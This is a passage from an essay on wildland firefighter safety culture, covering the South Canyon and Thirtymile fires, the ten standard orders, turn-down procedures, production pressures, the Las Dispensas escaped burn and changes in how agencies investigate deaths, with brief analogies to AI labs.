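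Kevin Erickson thought it "looked ugly down in there". He told Mackey he didn't like it, but he relied on Mackey's judgment. Several jumpers talked about how many of the orders and watch-outs they were breaking, but the work continued.

At about 11:35 that morning, a narrow run of fire reached the ridge, and Mackey told the crew they were pulling out, according to Petrilli. Another jumper, Dale Longanecker, radioed to suggest waiting for the helicopter to drop water. The water cooled the fire and everyone went back to work. At about 1:00 the fire flared up again, and some of the jumpers retreated 480 feet and discussed whether the line was safe. The helicopter dropped more water, and they went back down. Both times, the talk of leaving seems to have ended once the flames died down, although the slope, fuel and forecast had not changed.

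Forecasters had issued a red flag warning, meaning dangerous fire weather, at 7:20 the previous evening, but investigators could find nobody on the fire who had known about it. At 4:30 a.m. the dispatcher told the incident commander that a cold front was coming but did not mention the warning. Erickson knew about the front but thought it had already passed. The district had received ten such warnings since 1 June, and the district fire manager and the helicopter pilot no longer took them seriously enough.

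At about 3:55, the helicopter pilot saw small, inactive spot fires near the bottom of the west drainage. He heard people on the radio talking about spot fires and did not report the ones he had seen, according to *Fire Behavior Associated with the 1994 South Canyon Fire*, a later Forest Service reconstruction. The crews were fighting a different spot fire, up on the ridge. An engineer at an AI lab could just as easily see colleagues discussing a strange result and assume it was the one she had found, though that comparison is an inference.

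One objection did change what people did. Shortly after 3:00, Longanecker asked for help building more line farther down. Petrilli told him it was a bad idea when they were already struggling to hold the line they had. Three of them started down anyway, but stopped when trees near Longanecker burst into 100-foot flames. When the fire crossed the drainage, Petrilli radioed Mackey, who told the group to climb to an area that had already burned. All eight survived there under their fire shelters. Mackey went back along the line to help the others and died with them. Petrilli's group could see the danger better than most and were closer to burned ground, so speaking up was only part of the reason they lived.

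### A trigger point for the west flank

The South Canyon figures can illustrate how a trigger point might have worked, but the calculation relies on hindsight and does not come from any of the investigators.

At 3:30, the people on the west flank line were up to 1,880 feet from the ridge. Eight days after the fire, Petrilli and another survivor timed themselves on the steeper route they had used to escape. They covered 450 to 500 yards in eight minutes, or at least 170 feet a minute. At that pace, the farthest person on the line needed about 11 minutes to reach the ridge. Allowing two more minutes to pass the word and get everyone moving gives an escape time of 13 minutes. With a five-minute safety margin in case somebody fell, the crew would need 18 minutes of warning.

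The trigger distance then depends on how fast you expect the fire to move:

| Assumed rate of spread | When the fire moved at that rate | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|
| 70 feet an hour | The night and morning before the blowup | 21 feet |
| 195 feet a minute | Its first run after crossing the drainage | 3,510 feet |
| 595 feet a minute | Its average over the last two minutes | 10,710 feet |

Judging by the fire's behavior that morning, a crew could work almost beside it. By the last figure, the fire should have been two miles away. The slope from the bottom of the drainage to the ridge was only 1,190 feet long, so nowhere on it was far enough from the fire. The crew needed a trigger tied to whatever might speed the fire up, most obviously the wind.

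The crew started walking out at about 4:05, and the final run reached the ridge between 4:16 and 4:20. If they had agreed to leave when the front arrived, at about 3:20, they would have had nearly an hour. Leaving when trees began burning with 100-foot flames, at about 3:55, would have given them at least 21 minutes, which was just enough. Leaving when the fire crossed the drainage, at about 4:02, would have given them 14 to 18 minutes.

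These times are all estimates, and it is easy to choose a good trigger in hindsight. But the forecast issued the evening before predicted that the front would reach Grand Junction, to the west, between 2:00 and 3:00, with gusts of 30 to 35 miles an hour. Somebody who had seen it could have chosen the wind as a trigger that morning. However, that summer had ten red flag warnings in five weeks, so a crew with that trigger might often have left its line unnecessarily.

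### Putnam and the 1995 workshop

The investigators partly blamed a "can do" attitude, which they thought had led supervisors and firefighters to compromise the orders. Ted Putnam, an equipment specialist on the team who worked on human factors, refused to sign the report. Cordner cites Ivan Pupulidy, a retired Forest Service official, who says Putnam found this conclusion far too simple.

Putnam then organized a five-day workshop in Missoula in June 1995, which brought firefighters together with psychologists, sociologists and safety experts. *Findings From the Wildland Firefighters Human Factors Workshop* (Putnam, 1995) sets out his view that decision-making and organization collapse when conditions on the fireline become life-threatening. He thought South Canyon had involved both psychological and organizational failures, and that the agencies were badly placed to understand either because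 they had spent millions of dollars studying fire but very little studying firefighters.

Putnam also believed that 23 people who had died since 1990 might have survived if they had dropped their tools and equipment. South Canyon is better evidence for this than Mann Gulch, where the men did drop their tools. On the west flank, those who died had kept their tools and packs, and the investigators thought that dropping them would have greatly improved their chances. Petrilli carried his saw some distance uphill before he realized he still had it. He said that putting it down made him more frightened, and he walked faster.

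Workshop participants found that fire culture did not encourage what Weick called respectful interaction. They asked whether anyone on a crew could acceptably say that a fire was about to blow up, and whether everyone would have the courage to say it. They recommended that fire agencies borrow crew resource management, the training airlines use to help crews speak up and listen. Junior members learn to ask questions when uncertain and to state opinions to people of higher rank. Leaders have to ask for input and give people a legitimate way to disagree.

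According to another paper from the workshop, on the USDA Forest Service website, some of the trouble began hours before the fire blew up. The Prineville hotshots had to search for tools that morning and get food from a 7-Eleven, and dispatchers kept describing the fire as a low priority. The paper's suggestion that the crew arrived already stressed, and that their judgment may have suffered, is plausible but a guess.

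Much of the workshop's conclusions rested on expert opinion. The agencies kept good records of deaths but did not routinely collect reports of near misses, so participants had to rely on memory. Putnam saw the lack of near-miss reports as a serious problem in itself, because a near miss is a chance to spot a bad trend before anybody dies.

### Why crews carry on

In *Overcoming dysfunctional momentum* (2009), Barton and Sutcliffe compared interviews with 28 people involved in wildland firefighting to study what gets a group to change course once it has started on something. Sutcliffe also co-wrote the five principles with Weick.

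*Learning When to Stop Momentum*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines dysfunctional momentum as continuing to work toward an original goal without pausing to re-examine it, despite signs that one should. Its example is a planned 300-acre burn in New Mexico in May 2000. A small patch of flame kept coming back each time the crew thought it was out. It eventually escaped and became the Cerro Grande fire, which burned about 47,000 acres and destroyed 300 homes and laboratory buildings.

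The interviews suggested that groups changed course after re-evaluating what they were doing. Noticing an early warning sign was necessary but not enough to prompt this. Usually, somebody had to voice a concern or ask for other points of view. Judging by the summary in strategy+business' *The Need for Midcourse Corrections*, it also helped to point out specifically what could happen if the group ignored the sign. Institutional pressures and self-interest affected whether the group then changed direction.

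An MIT Sloan Management Review article advises people to deliberately interrupt their work and ask what the story is now, whether it has changed, and, if so, what they should do differently. The article also warns against deferring to leaders who may not know any more than everyone else, a description that seems to fit Erickson and Mackey.

South Canyon doesn't fit this theory well. People voiced concerns several times. Mackey and a squad leader discussed whether they should be building line downhill, and the two flareups were natural interruptions. But nobody used those pauses to get new information, for instance by asking for a forecast or sending someone to watch the bottom of the drainage. A pause may not help much if people return to the same plan without learning anything new.

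The interviews also can't show how often pauses prevent accidents. People may remember a concern that turned out to be right more easily than the many that came to nothing.

### Rules as a way to start talking

A checklist can give people a reason to raise a concern. Jahn (2016), in *Adapting Safety Rules in a High Reliability Context*, studied how this works in two helicopter crews she called Manzanita and West Fork. She had been a wildland firefighter for eight years, three of them at West Fork. She interviewed 27 people and asked each to describe a memorable incident that had taught them something. She did not ask about safety rules in the first five interviews, but people kept recalling conversations about them, so she began asking more.

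At Manzanita, where nearly half the members were in their first year on the crew, people mostly used the rules to teach. One experienced member described pointing things out to newcomers from the helicopter before landing, such as which way the wind was pushing the fire and where the best burned ground was. The rule about safety zones gave him a reason to say this aloud. After each shift, the crew compared what it had done with the rules, and everybody was expected to contribute. A supervisor said this made people look for things during the day to bring up later.

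West Fork's members averaged 11 fire seasons of experience and treated one another as experts. They used the rules more often to win arguments. A firefighter whom Jahn calls Robin remembered a man who was eager to start work on a fire. Robin and the others went down a risk checklist, answered "no, no, no, no", and showed him the result. Robin's lesson was "When things are moving too fast, just take out your rules".

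Each approach has a weakness. Manzanita's may produce people who follow rules cautiously without learning to improvise, and Jahn thinks West Fork's members might concentrate so hard on asserting their own view that they miss something. Speaking up to senior managers was difficult even for confident crews. One West Fork member said he saw whole crews stand silent at debriefings on large fires. The study covers only two crews and depends on what people remembered saying. We can't tell from it whether either approach prevents injuries, but firefighters in the study did use a list to open a discussion they might otherwise have avoided.

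### Are the orders absolute?

Investigators were citing violations of the orders to explain deaths as early as the 1960s, but the argument over this became much more bitter after South Canyon. According to Coolidge, the report outraged some of the families. Quentin Rhoades, a smokejumper who had survived with Petrilli's group, raised a different objection in a newspaper column, writing that smokejumpers and hotshots often broke the orders when they judged from experience that they could, and would keep doing so because the job required it. In 1995, the secretaries of agriculture and the interior took the opposite position in a joint memo: "We Don't Break Them; We Don't Bend Them."

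The agencies changed their procedures too. Among other reforms after South Canyon, they required incident commanders to ensure full compliance with all ten orders and deal with any watch-outs that applied (NWCG, 2023). They also issued guidance on turn-downs, the formal refusal of an unsafe assignment.

There is a good case for treating the orders as absolute. People judge exceptions badly when they are tired, busy and have broken the rules before without harm. The jumpers on Storm King were experienced, but they knowingly broke the orders and misjudged the risk, which counts against Rhoades's defense of using experience. Posting a lookout and getting a forecast would have taken very little effort. *Epic Human Failure on June 30, 2013*, a paper on the Yarnell Hill fire in Arizona, which killed 19 hotshots, treats the orders as prescriptive and notes that thousands of firefighters review them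 every year in refresher training. Firm rules also help whoever has the least authority. Robin's checklist worked because it had some official standing. If the crew had regarded it as only advice, the eager firefighter could have argued with each item.

Critics reply that nobody can follow all the orders literally. Even the Manzanita supervisor, who took them seriously, told Jahn that it was sometimes hard to follow every order and that any fire involved several watch-outs. According to a report to the federal workplace safety regulator, republished by Colorado Firecamp, the lists are fairly easy to recite, but applying them appears to be a problem.

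The critics object mainly to how investigators use the orders after an accident. If fire caught people, their escape route was inadequate, so an investigator will nearly always find at least one broken order. That finding does little to explain the deaths unless we also know how often crews break the same order and come home safely, which the agencies were not recording in 1995. A list of violations can also draw attention away from managers. Coolidge complains that the South Canyon report gave much more space to the firefighters' mistakes than to the agencies' failures. The complaint is broadly fair, although the investigators did fault dispatching, weather information and district management.

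Punishment may also make people less willing to talk. Jahn reports that after the Thirtymile fire in 2001, one firefighter faced criminal charges for breaking the orders, and argues that blame leads to silence and self-protection. *"Discursive Opening" and Closing in Organizational Self-Study* (Thackaberry, 2004) examines the Forest Service's study of its own safety problems. The firefighters who took part imagined a culture that would encourage them to think instead of just obeying rules.

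The critics seem right about investigations, but the agencies seem right about at least some of what a crew should do before it starts. Jahn classes all the orders and watch-outs as abstract goals that people have to interpret. This is true of "think clearly", but a crew can check whether it has posted a lookout, got a forecast and told everyone the way out. It could treat those items as absolute even though the rest are less clear. Investigators have already moved some way toward the critics' view. Coolidge reports that their interagency guide now advises against a separate analysis of the orders and watch-outs, because violations are symptoms and not causes. In its later learning reviews, the Forest Service goes further and asks why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

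## What pushes crews to take risks, and what lets them refuse?

Production pressure rarely comes as an order to do something dangerous. Nobody told the smokejumpers at South Canyon to ignore their doubts, but work on the fireline would continue unless somebody decided to stop it.

Fire agencies have a formal way to refuse an assignment, called a turn-down, and firefighters carry the instructions in their pockets. But a crew that refuses can lose money and goodwill, and someone else may then face the same danger.

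### Deadlines, houses and hazard pay

A 1935 policy required agencies to put out each new fire by 10 a.m. the next day, according to Bellisle and Brown (2026) in *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly*. A crew still cutting line at dawn knew time was short without a supervisor saying so. Michael Dudley, a retired Forest Service fire director, told Bellisle and Brown that the policy is why forests are now overgrown. Small fires clear out dead material, and without them fuel builds up, so the policy made the work more dangerous for later crews too.

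Agencies gradually moved away from the 10 a.m. policy, but many other pressures remained. Cordner argues that official histories of firefighter safety give too much credit to fatal accidents and agency programs, and neglect outside forces. She sorts these forces into four groups: social and demographic change, money and technology, politics, and people's effects on the landscape, such as building houses in forests.

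Protecting houses can leave crews elsewhere with less support. A forest supervisor told Cordner about a 50,000-acre fire that had only one hotshot crew and no aircraft, because most crews on big fires were protecting homes. Crews sent to the houses may end up on a hill with fire below them and only one road out.

Fire managers also talk about "political smokes", which matter mainly because the public can see them. Cordner watched an operations chief praise a supervisor for cleaning some up and "making lots of friends out there". Firefighters called a showy release of water or retardant from an aircraft a "CNN drop". These drops can hit people on the ground or knock trees onto them.

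Pay adds a more personal pressure. Almost all federal crews get hazard pay, an hourly bonus for working on an uncontrolled fire. A former hotshot superintendent said base pay was so low that people had to work as many hours as they could each year. At morning briefings, firefighters talked about which "lucky" crews would get the bonus that day. High housing costs add to the pressure. Cordner met firefighters who lived in their vehicles or in a friend's closet. Turnover resulting from these conditions left experienced people constantly supervising new ones.

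Outside forces can also reduce danger. Drones with infrared cameras can detect hot spots in smoke that a crew would otherwise have to walk through. Cordner's evidence shows what firefighters believed influenced them, but she did not measure whether those who needed the bonus more took greater risks.

### What firefighters told Life First

In 2016, the Forest Service required its fire employees, an estimated 8,100 people, to spend a day discussing safety in small groups as part of a program called Life First. Afterwards, participants could fill in an anonymous survey. *The US Forest Service Life First safety initiative* (Flores and Haire, 2022) analyzes the 2,601 returned surveys, which contained 7,621 answers to five open-ended questions. The questions asked people what "unnecessary exposure to risk" meant to them and where they commonly saw it.

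Agencies already had a concept of acceptable risk, meaning the small chance of injury that remains when people do a necessary job carefully. Unnecessary exposure is additional danger that does little or nothing for the work. Nearly 200 respondents disliked the phrase "unnecessary exposure", and one called it insulting to suggest that firefighters accepted such risks. Most people struggled to define it but could easily give examples.

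Flores and Haire did not start with a list of categories. They identified more than 150 themes in the answers, discussed early results with fire managers, and grouped the themes by the kind of work involved. Four kinds stood out:

| Work | What respondents described | What they thought was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Long trips after long shifts; speeding to fires | Travel budgets, wanting to get home, a habit of urgency |
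| Mop-up | Putting out smoke that posed no threat, sometimes on unsafe ground | Complaints from residents, overly strict standards, keeping crews in work |
| Aviation | Ineffective drops; flying in bad weather | Politicians, news coverage, pilots and contractors |
| Communication | Conflicting objectives; people afraid to disagree | Several agencies on one fire, distant managers, fear of reprisal |

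Over half the respondents named driving as one of their most dangerous routine tasks. Some blamed shrinking lodging budgets, which meant that crews drove home after a full day's work in the woods. One respondent had watched a governor demand retardant on steep ground, though the local manager had explained that it probably wouldn't work there. The manager eventually sent in a hotshot crew and some retardant, and "it did no good". On another fire, a 20-person crew had to hike half a mile into an area that had already been mopped up for three days, because journalists were going to fly over it. Somebody told the crew to stir up some smoke if they could, since there was none left.

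Flores and Haire say ordinary work matters partly because people see the same small risk so often that they stop regarding it as a choice. It probably also matters because its risks prompt fewer precautions and less investigation, though this is an inference. A crew under a steep, burning slope knows to check its escape route, but nobody posts a lookout before driving home. If a tired driver arrives safely, there is no accident to investigate. Such risks add up. *Unfair Math*, a July 2026 essay from the wildfire website The Lookout, reports that more firefighters die in vehicle accidents than when fire overruns them.

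These jobs also often achieve very little. It may be reasonable to walk among dead trees to stop a fire from reaching a town, but not to put out a smoldering patch that can't spread, even though a falling tree is equally likely to hit you.

The survey can't show which tasks are the most dangerous, because respondents reported where they commonly saw unnecessary risk, which favors everyday work over rare emergencies. Fifty-seven percent of them attended sessions in the southern and eastern regions, which are usually wetter than the West, and answering was voluntary. The Forest Service designed the survey to get feedback for its leaders, not to do research. The survey is still good evidence that many firefighters saw unnecessary risk in everyday work and did not think they alone were responsible for it.

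Pride is harder to separate from the other pressures. Respondents described a culture of hard work, self-reliance and finishing the job. Any supervisor would want these qualities on a fire, but Flores and Haire think the same attitude makes crews more likely to give in when a politician or a homeowner wants to see action. Managers can also feel that keeping people on a fire is a way of looking after them, because the overtime pays their bills.

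### The Las Dispensas burn

Pressure can also push people to start a fire. In a prescribed burn, crews burn an area under planned conditions to remove fuel that could feed a later wildfire. The Forest Service lit one at Las Dispensas, near Las Vegas, New Mexico, on 6 April 2022, and lost control of it that afternoon. The fire later merged with another escaped burn, and together they burned more than 341,000 acres and 903 structures, according to Wildfire Today's *US Forest Service to resume prescribed fires*.

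The Las Dispensas prescribed burn was meant to protect the water supply of about 17,000 people, and the work was badly behind schedule. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022), a government shutdown, a court order protecting the Mexican spotted owl, and the pandemic had delayed it for two years. High winds stopped burning in November 2021, and wind and snow stopped it again the following March. Meanwhile, the agency planned to increase the area it treated nationally from at most three million acres a year to four million. Forest and district staff and the burn boss, who runs the operation, all expected to start catching up.

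On 6 April, a crew was available, the smoke would disperse, and the forecast was within the plan's limits. There were also weak warning signs. An inmate crew had dropped out two days earlier. The day before the burn, a supervisor and some hotshots had discussed whether the cut branches near the fireline were too dense. Recent snow made the fuel seem moist, but samples showed it was drying. Some people thought the dry conditions would make the burn riskier but accepted the assignment anyway.

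| Time | What happened | Latest humidity reading |
|---|---|---|
| 11:34 a.m. | Crew lights a test fire; a single tree goes up in flames | 30% |
| 12:34 p.m. | Burn boss reports that the test was successful | 25% |
| 1:35 p.m. | First small spot fire | 22% |
| 2:26 p.m. | Larger spot fire, contained at a quarter of an acre | 23% |
| 3:45 p.m. | Crew starts lighting again after a pause | 18% |
| 3:55 p.m. | Burn boss reports several spot fires and says lighting has stopped | 18% |
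| 4:06 p.m. | Burn boss reports about a dozen spot fires and asks for backup | 10% |
| After 4:38 p.m. | District ranger declares a wildfire | 10% |

The backup crews were at a training exercise in Taos.

The reviewers found that the staff had followed their approved plan. They also found that district employees felt pressure to "accomplish the mission", which may have led them to take more risk. In their view, the need to catch up and the narrow opportunity to burn led people to take risks they did not foresee.

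The test fire was the last easy chance to call off the burn. The crew lit it on a knob with little heavy fuel, where they could quickly put it out. This was sensible for controlling the test, but a good result there was weak evidence of how the heavier fuel elsewhere would burn. After the 2:26 spot fire, the crew paused, contained it and went back to lighting, much as the South Canyon crew had gone back to work after each flareup.

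The evidence that the crew rushed is mixed. Early in the afternoon, several supervisors agreed to be patient and not to try to finish in one day. The reviewers, who had 14 days from the agency's chief to produce a draft, gave the finding about pressure one sentence and no supporting quotations. They also found problems that could have caused the escape without any pressure, including poor estimates of the fuel and too few people in reserve.

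Las Dispensas was not unusual in this respect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 43 escaped burns. It found that burn bosses had often felt pressure to light fires during short spells of suitable weather, to meet targets or to avoid losing funding, The Durango Herald reported.

The Las Dispensas reviewers suggested that the supervisors in charge of lighting and containing a burn should document whether they agree with the test result or the decision to go ahead. This seems especially useful because someone with doubts would have to either state them or sign against their own judgment. After a separate national review, the Forest Service also required administrators to attend all high-complexity burns, according to Lohmann. That could make it easier to stop, unless the administrator is the person who most wants the acres burned.

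### Full suppression in 2026

The Forest Service was under pressure to burn more in 2022, but it is now under pressure to burn less. OPB's *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told his department to presume that it would fully suppress every wildfire, and restricted prescribed burning later in the season. USDA (2026) announced that the Forest Service would continue its own full suppression strategy. *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (Sommer, 2026) reports that controlled burning had already fallen by almost half in 2025. Jane Darnell, who retired from the Forest Service in 2020, told News From The States that the new directions looked like a return to the 10 a.m. policy.

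Officials say crews can comply without taking unsafe risks. Interior told Bellisle and Brown that experienced managers still choose the safest and most effective tactics. The Forest Service's version lets crews work away from the fire's edge when a risk assessment calls for it, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Tom Schultz outlines 2026 Forest Service fire strategy* (2026). But some veterans quoted in Firehouse's *Aggressive Fire Tactics Endanger Wildland Firefighters, Experts Say* (2026) insisted that incident commanders, not officials in offices, should choose tactics.

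The authority to let a fire burn has moved too. Richards (2026), in *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*, reports that Brian Fennessy, chief of the new Wildland Fire Service, wants firefighters to make that decision instead of land agencies. The Nevada Independent's *The Trump admin upended how we fight fire* reports that officials responsible for forest health no longer make the final decision. A crew boss can still object that a slope is too steep, but it is probably harder now to object that the fire isn't worth fighting, which is the objection many Life First respondents wanted to make about political smokes.

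Some evidence supports the administration's approach. Forest Service chief Tom Schultz told Congress that in 2025 national forests had their most wildfire starts since 2016, but only a little over half the ten-year average acreage burned (Schultz 2026). The agency also had its best record in 12 years at stopping fires in the first attack. But one season isn't enough to separate the effects of policy from those of weather, and 2026 became the West's worst fire season in years. Before the change, Interior's agencies were already putting out 98 percent of the fires they handled.

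The number of federal employees who could fight fires fell from 18,700 in 2024 to a little over 17,000 in July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The GAO found that the Forest Service's whole workforce had shrunk by about 20 percent. Schultz said the agency was "fully staffed", with more than 11,800 firefighters, but National Forest Advocates cites a workforce survey that it says contradicts him. Both may be partly right, because an agency can fill its firefighting jobs and still lose foresters and office staff who used to help on fires in busy summers. Fewer people would mean longer shifts for those who remain, or more pressure on each crew to accept assignments.

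On 27 June 2026, a fire in Colorado overran five members of a helicopter crew who were fighting it on the ground. Three died and two went to the hospital with burns. Timothy Ingalsbee, a former federal firefighter who now campaigns on fire policy, asked why the crew had been attacking that fire at all. When Bellisle and Brown wrote about the deaths three days later, officials had not said what the crew was trying to do, so we can't tell from their report whether full suppression contributed to the deaths.

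### How to turn down an assignment

The procedure for a turn-down is in the NWCG's *Incident Response Pocket Guide* (2025), a small book of checklists for people working in the field. The procedure has changed little over the years, and *How to Properly Refuse Risk* (2003) defines a turn-down almost the same way as the current guidance. The steps below follow the NWCG's *Refusing Risk*.

1. The firefighter assesses the risk and looks for a safer way to do the job. Possible grounds for refusing include unsafe work practices, dangerous conditions, defective equipment, and a crew without the right qualifications or experience.
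2. If they can't negotiate an alternative, the firefighter tells their supervisor directly that they are turning down the assignment as given, and records the reasons.
3. The supervisor immediately tells the safety officer. If there isn't one, the supervisor tells the section chief or the incident commander.
4. If the supervisor asks another crew to do the job, they must tell that crew that someone has already refused it, and why.
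5. Somebody should report the hazard through SAFENET, the reporting system for ground operations, or SAFECOM, which covers aviation.

The first step, offering an alternative, makes a refusal easier to accept, because a crew boss who says "not that way, but we could do it from the road" is still trying to get the job done. This step also makes speaking up harder for anyone who sees a problem but doesn't know how to fix it, although the NWCG asks for alternatives only "to the degree possible".

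The fourth step stops a supervisor from quietly asking one crew after another until somebody agrees. Without it, the second crew might take the request as a sign that the job was fine. Knowing who refused can also help. A Forest Service manager told Cordner that crews from the Oregon Department of Forestry had refused to cut trees in a patch of dead timber. He found this very revealing because he thought of that department as willing to go after a fire "at all costs". The step's weakness is that the duty falls on the supervisor, who may be in a hurry and may disagree with the refusal.

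A crew that turns down an assignment takes itself out of danger, and the supervisor must pass on the warning, but the operation continues and another crew can still accept the job. A similar right in an AI lab would let a researcher step back from a release, but not delay or stop it.

One of the Life First respondents described what can happen next. His crew, which included some inexperienced people, had hiked three hours downhill to wrap a building in fire-resistant material. The fire seemed to be coming toward them, so they hurried back up, a climb of 2,000 to 3,000 feet that took five hours. The next day, the incident commander wanted them to go down again with more material and two days of food and water.

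The crew boss refused because his people were tired and the extra weight would slow them even more, but he said he would accept if a helicopter carried the gear. The commander argued and then agreed. Somebody gave the pilot the wrong coordinates. When he finally reached the landing spot, his rotor struck something and he had to drop the load. The crew then pushed through thick brush to recover it and finished the job.

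The procedure worked, in that the crew boss gave his reasons, offered an alternative and got it. But he moved some of the risk from his crew to the pilot, and nobody seems to have asked whether the building was worth risking either of them. Because nobody was hurt, no agency reviewed what happened.

### Who speaks up, and what it costs

A right to refuse helps only people who notice the danger and feel able to refuse. For *Career stages in wildland firefighting*, Lewis, Hall and Black (2011) interviewed 36 US firefighters about why they did or did not voice concerns. Their reasons depended a good deal on how long they had been doing the job.

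Rookies often couldn't tell what the fire or the weather was doing, so they relied on others to keep them safe. When something did worry them, they feared the stigma of saying so or thought nobody would listen. Firefighters in mid-career could see and describe a risk much better and felt more confident about raising it, but social pressure could still keep them quiet. The most experienced people, who often led crews, felt less of this pressure, but they could become complacent or be too busy running things to notice risks.

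This is awkward for a crew that relies on any member to speak up. The people most willing to object may be looking at a map or talking on the radio, while a rookie who sees the danger may not recognize it. Telling everyone to speak up would address only the reluctance to object. Rookies also need to learn what danger looks like, and leaders need somebody to watch for it while they are busy. The study's 36 interviews can suggest these patterns but can't show how common they are.

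People in the Life First survey also reported a fear of retaliation for disagreeing. Neither study was designed to count turn-downs or follow the people who made them, so it is hard to say how often retaliation happens. Some consequences of refusing are easier to see. A crew that turns down work on an uncontrolled fire may lose hours of hazard pay, and another crew may do the job safely and make the first one look timid.

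Crews that refuse assignments can also face criticism from outside. In July 2026, the commentator Franklin Carroll accused elite crews of using "selective refusal of lawful assignments" to control how agencies fought large fires. He argued that firefighters had worked the same ground safely for decades. The Lookout, which quoted him, replied that the forests are now far more dangerous, partly because earlier generations put out so many fires.

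Carroll does have a point about what happens to the fire after a refusal. On the Aspen Acres fire in Colorado that month, managers decided not to send crews into a steep, broken area full of dead trees. The fire could then keep growing, so hundreds of other firefighters had to cut dead trees and build lines farther away, and spent thousands of hours driving to and from the work. The Lookout judged that this exposed people to more risk in total than a direct attack would have, but that a direct attack would probably have failed.

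## How did fire agencies change the way they investigate deaths?

The way an agency investigates one death can affect what firefighters tell it after the next one. The Forest Service used to look mainly for broken rules. Since 2014 it has asked why people's actions made sense to them at the time. The Interior Department still runs a more traditional inquiry, and people disagree about whether the newer approach teaches firefighters more or mostly shields their managers from blame.

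### The 2005 guide

The U.S. Forest Service's *Accident Investigation Guide* (2005) attributes most accidents to "failures to observe established policies, procedures, and controls". After a death, an entrapment or the use of a fire shelter, the agency sent a team from outside the unit involved. A senior official led the team, and the other members normally included a chief investigator, a safety manager, a union representative and a law enforcement officer. The officer logged the evidence and everyone who handled it. The team wrote a factual section and a separate evaluation of management, and presented both to a review board.

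The guide's stated purpose was prevention, and disciplinary and legal inquiries were supposed to run separately. But if the team found signs of misconduct, its leader had to tell a senior safety official, who decided what to do next. A firefighter could reasonably have wondered who else would see their statement.

Ivan Pupulidy, who led the Forest Service's move away from this method, and the consultant Crista Vesel think it suited machines better than people. If a watch stops, someone can find and replace the broken part, but a fire crew adapts as it works, so a shortcut that saves a house one day may kill someone the next. *The Learning Review* (Pupulidy and Vesel, 2017) also describes a double standard. Agencies expect novices to follow the rules and experts to adapt them. Managers reward an expert whose adaptation works, but if it ends badly, investigators judge the expert by the rules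 for novices.

### The Thirtymile fire

On 10 July 2001, Ellreese Daniels was in charge of a fire crew and of the Thirtymile fire, in the Chewuch River canyon in Washington State. His crew was resting when two engines drove past to look for spot fires farther up the road. The engines' work on those fires drew the crew back into firefighting, and the fire trapped Daniels and 13 others. Four of them, aged 18 to 30, died on a rocky slope beside the road after breathing superheated air under their fire shelters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crew boss charged in deaths of 4 firefighters during 2001 blaze* (2006). The other ten firefighters and two campers survived.

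Forest Service investigators found that fire bosses had ignored signs of danger, underestimated the fire and let it cut off their only escape route, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firefighter takes plea in ’01 deaths*. The agency disciplined nine other fire commanders, The Spokesman-Review reported in *Charges alarm fire crews*.

Daniels had told the investigators that he repeatedly called to the people on the rocks to come down to the road. They believed him, and the official account blamed the four people who died for disregarding an order. He had given no such order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Fire Incident Commander Pleads Guilty to Making False Statements* (2008).

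In 2002, Congress passed Public Law 107-203, which requires the Agriculture Department's inspector general to investigate whenever a fire overruns or traps a Forest Service firefighter and kills them, independently of the Forest Service's own inquiry. At the end of 2006, prosecutors charged Daniels with four counts of involuntary manslaughter and seven of lying to investigators, in what may have been the first criminal case against a wildland firefighter over the deaths of colleagues. In April 2008, he pleaded guilty to two misdemeanor counts of making false statements, and prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges. A judge sentenced him to three years of probation and 90 days of work release, which meant spending his nights locked up, according to Wildfire Today's *Ellreese Daniels sentenced to 90 days work-release*.

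Many firefighters thought the charges were a mistake. Bill Gabbert, then executive director of the International Association of Wildland Fire, said the inspector general's staff were experts in white-collar crime and knew nothing about investigating fires. His association wanted Congress to remove the law's focus on criminal fault and agencies to separate the search for fault from the search for lessons. The Forest Service did not ask for an exemption, and IATP quoted Rounsaville, a Forest Service official, as saying, "We don't expect immunity."

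No one seems to have surveyed firefighters about whether they became less willing to talk. The nearest evidence is an informal survey that Gabbert's association emailed to its members soon after the charges, which received 3,362 responses. In FireRescue1's *Survey*, 36 percent of full-time wildland firefighters said they would make themselves less available for fires, but 39 percent of those who fought fires for a living said the charges would not change how they worked. The respondents chose to reply and were describing only what they intended to do, and the association was campaigning on the issue. A spokeswoman for the Idaho Panhandle National Forests told The Spokesman-Review that, to her knowledge, nobody there had changed their career plans.

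Pupulidy and Vesel say that firefighters grew distrustful and shared less after reading investigation reports. This is plausible, but they give no figures and are defending a method they designed.

Fear of punishment gives people a reason to lie, though we don't know that this is why Daniels lied in the Thirtymile case. But it took an investigation with criminal powers to clear the names of the dead, as the US attorney pointed out when Daniels pleaded guilty.

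### Three new procedures

In 2006 the Forest Service began to look harder at its death rate, which had consistently been three to four times that of the National Park Service and the Bureau of Land Management, according to its *Safety Journey Background* (2016). It started with near misses, for which its *Facilitative Learning Analysis Implementation Guide* (2007) introduced a group review called the *facilitated learning analysis*. Putnam had complained in 1995 that agencies were losing information from near misses. Everyone involved in a near miss is also still alive to explain what they were thinking.

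The steps are fairly simple in the current rulebook from NIFC:

1. A manager signs a document authorizing the review, and someone who was not involved in the event agrees to lead it.
2. The people who were there reconstruct what happened, sometimes on a sand table, which is a rough model of the terrain.
3. They discuss the underlying reasons for the result, what each of them learned, and what they would do differently.
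4. The facilitator writes a report, normally within two weeks, that identifies people by their jobs and not their names.

Deaths are harder to investigate, partly because so many organizations want to interview the same few people. To address this, the Forest Service adopted the *Coordinated Response Protocol* in 2014 for incidents with a death or at least three people in the hospital, according to Wildfire Today's *USFS to use new serious accident review system* (2014). The protocol uses the incident command system to organize everyone who arrives afterwards, including counselors, police, the union, human resources and the reviewers. One aim is to reduce how often survivors have to tell their story. The Forest Service also tries to coordinate with outside bodies such as the workplace safety regulator and the inspector general, but it can't tell them not to investigate.

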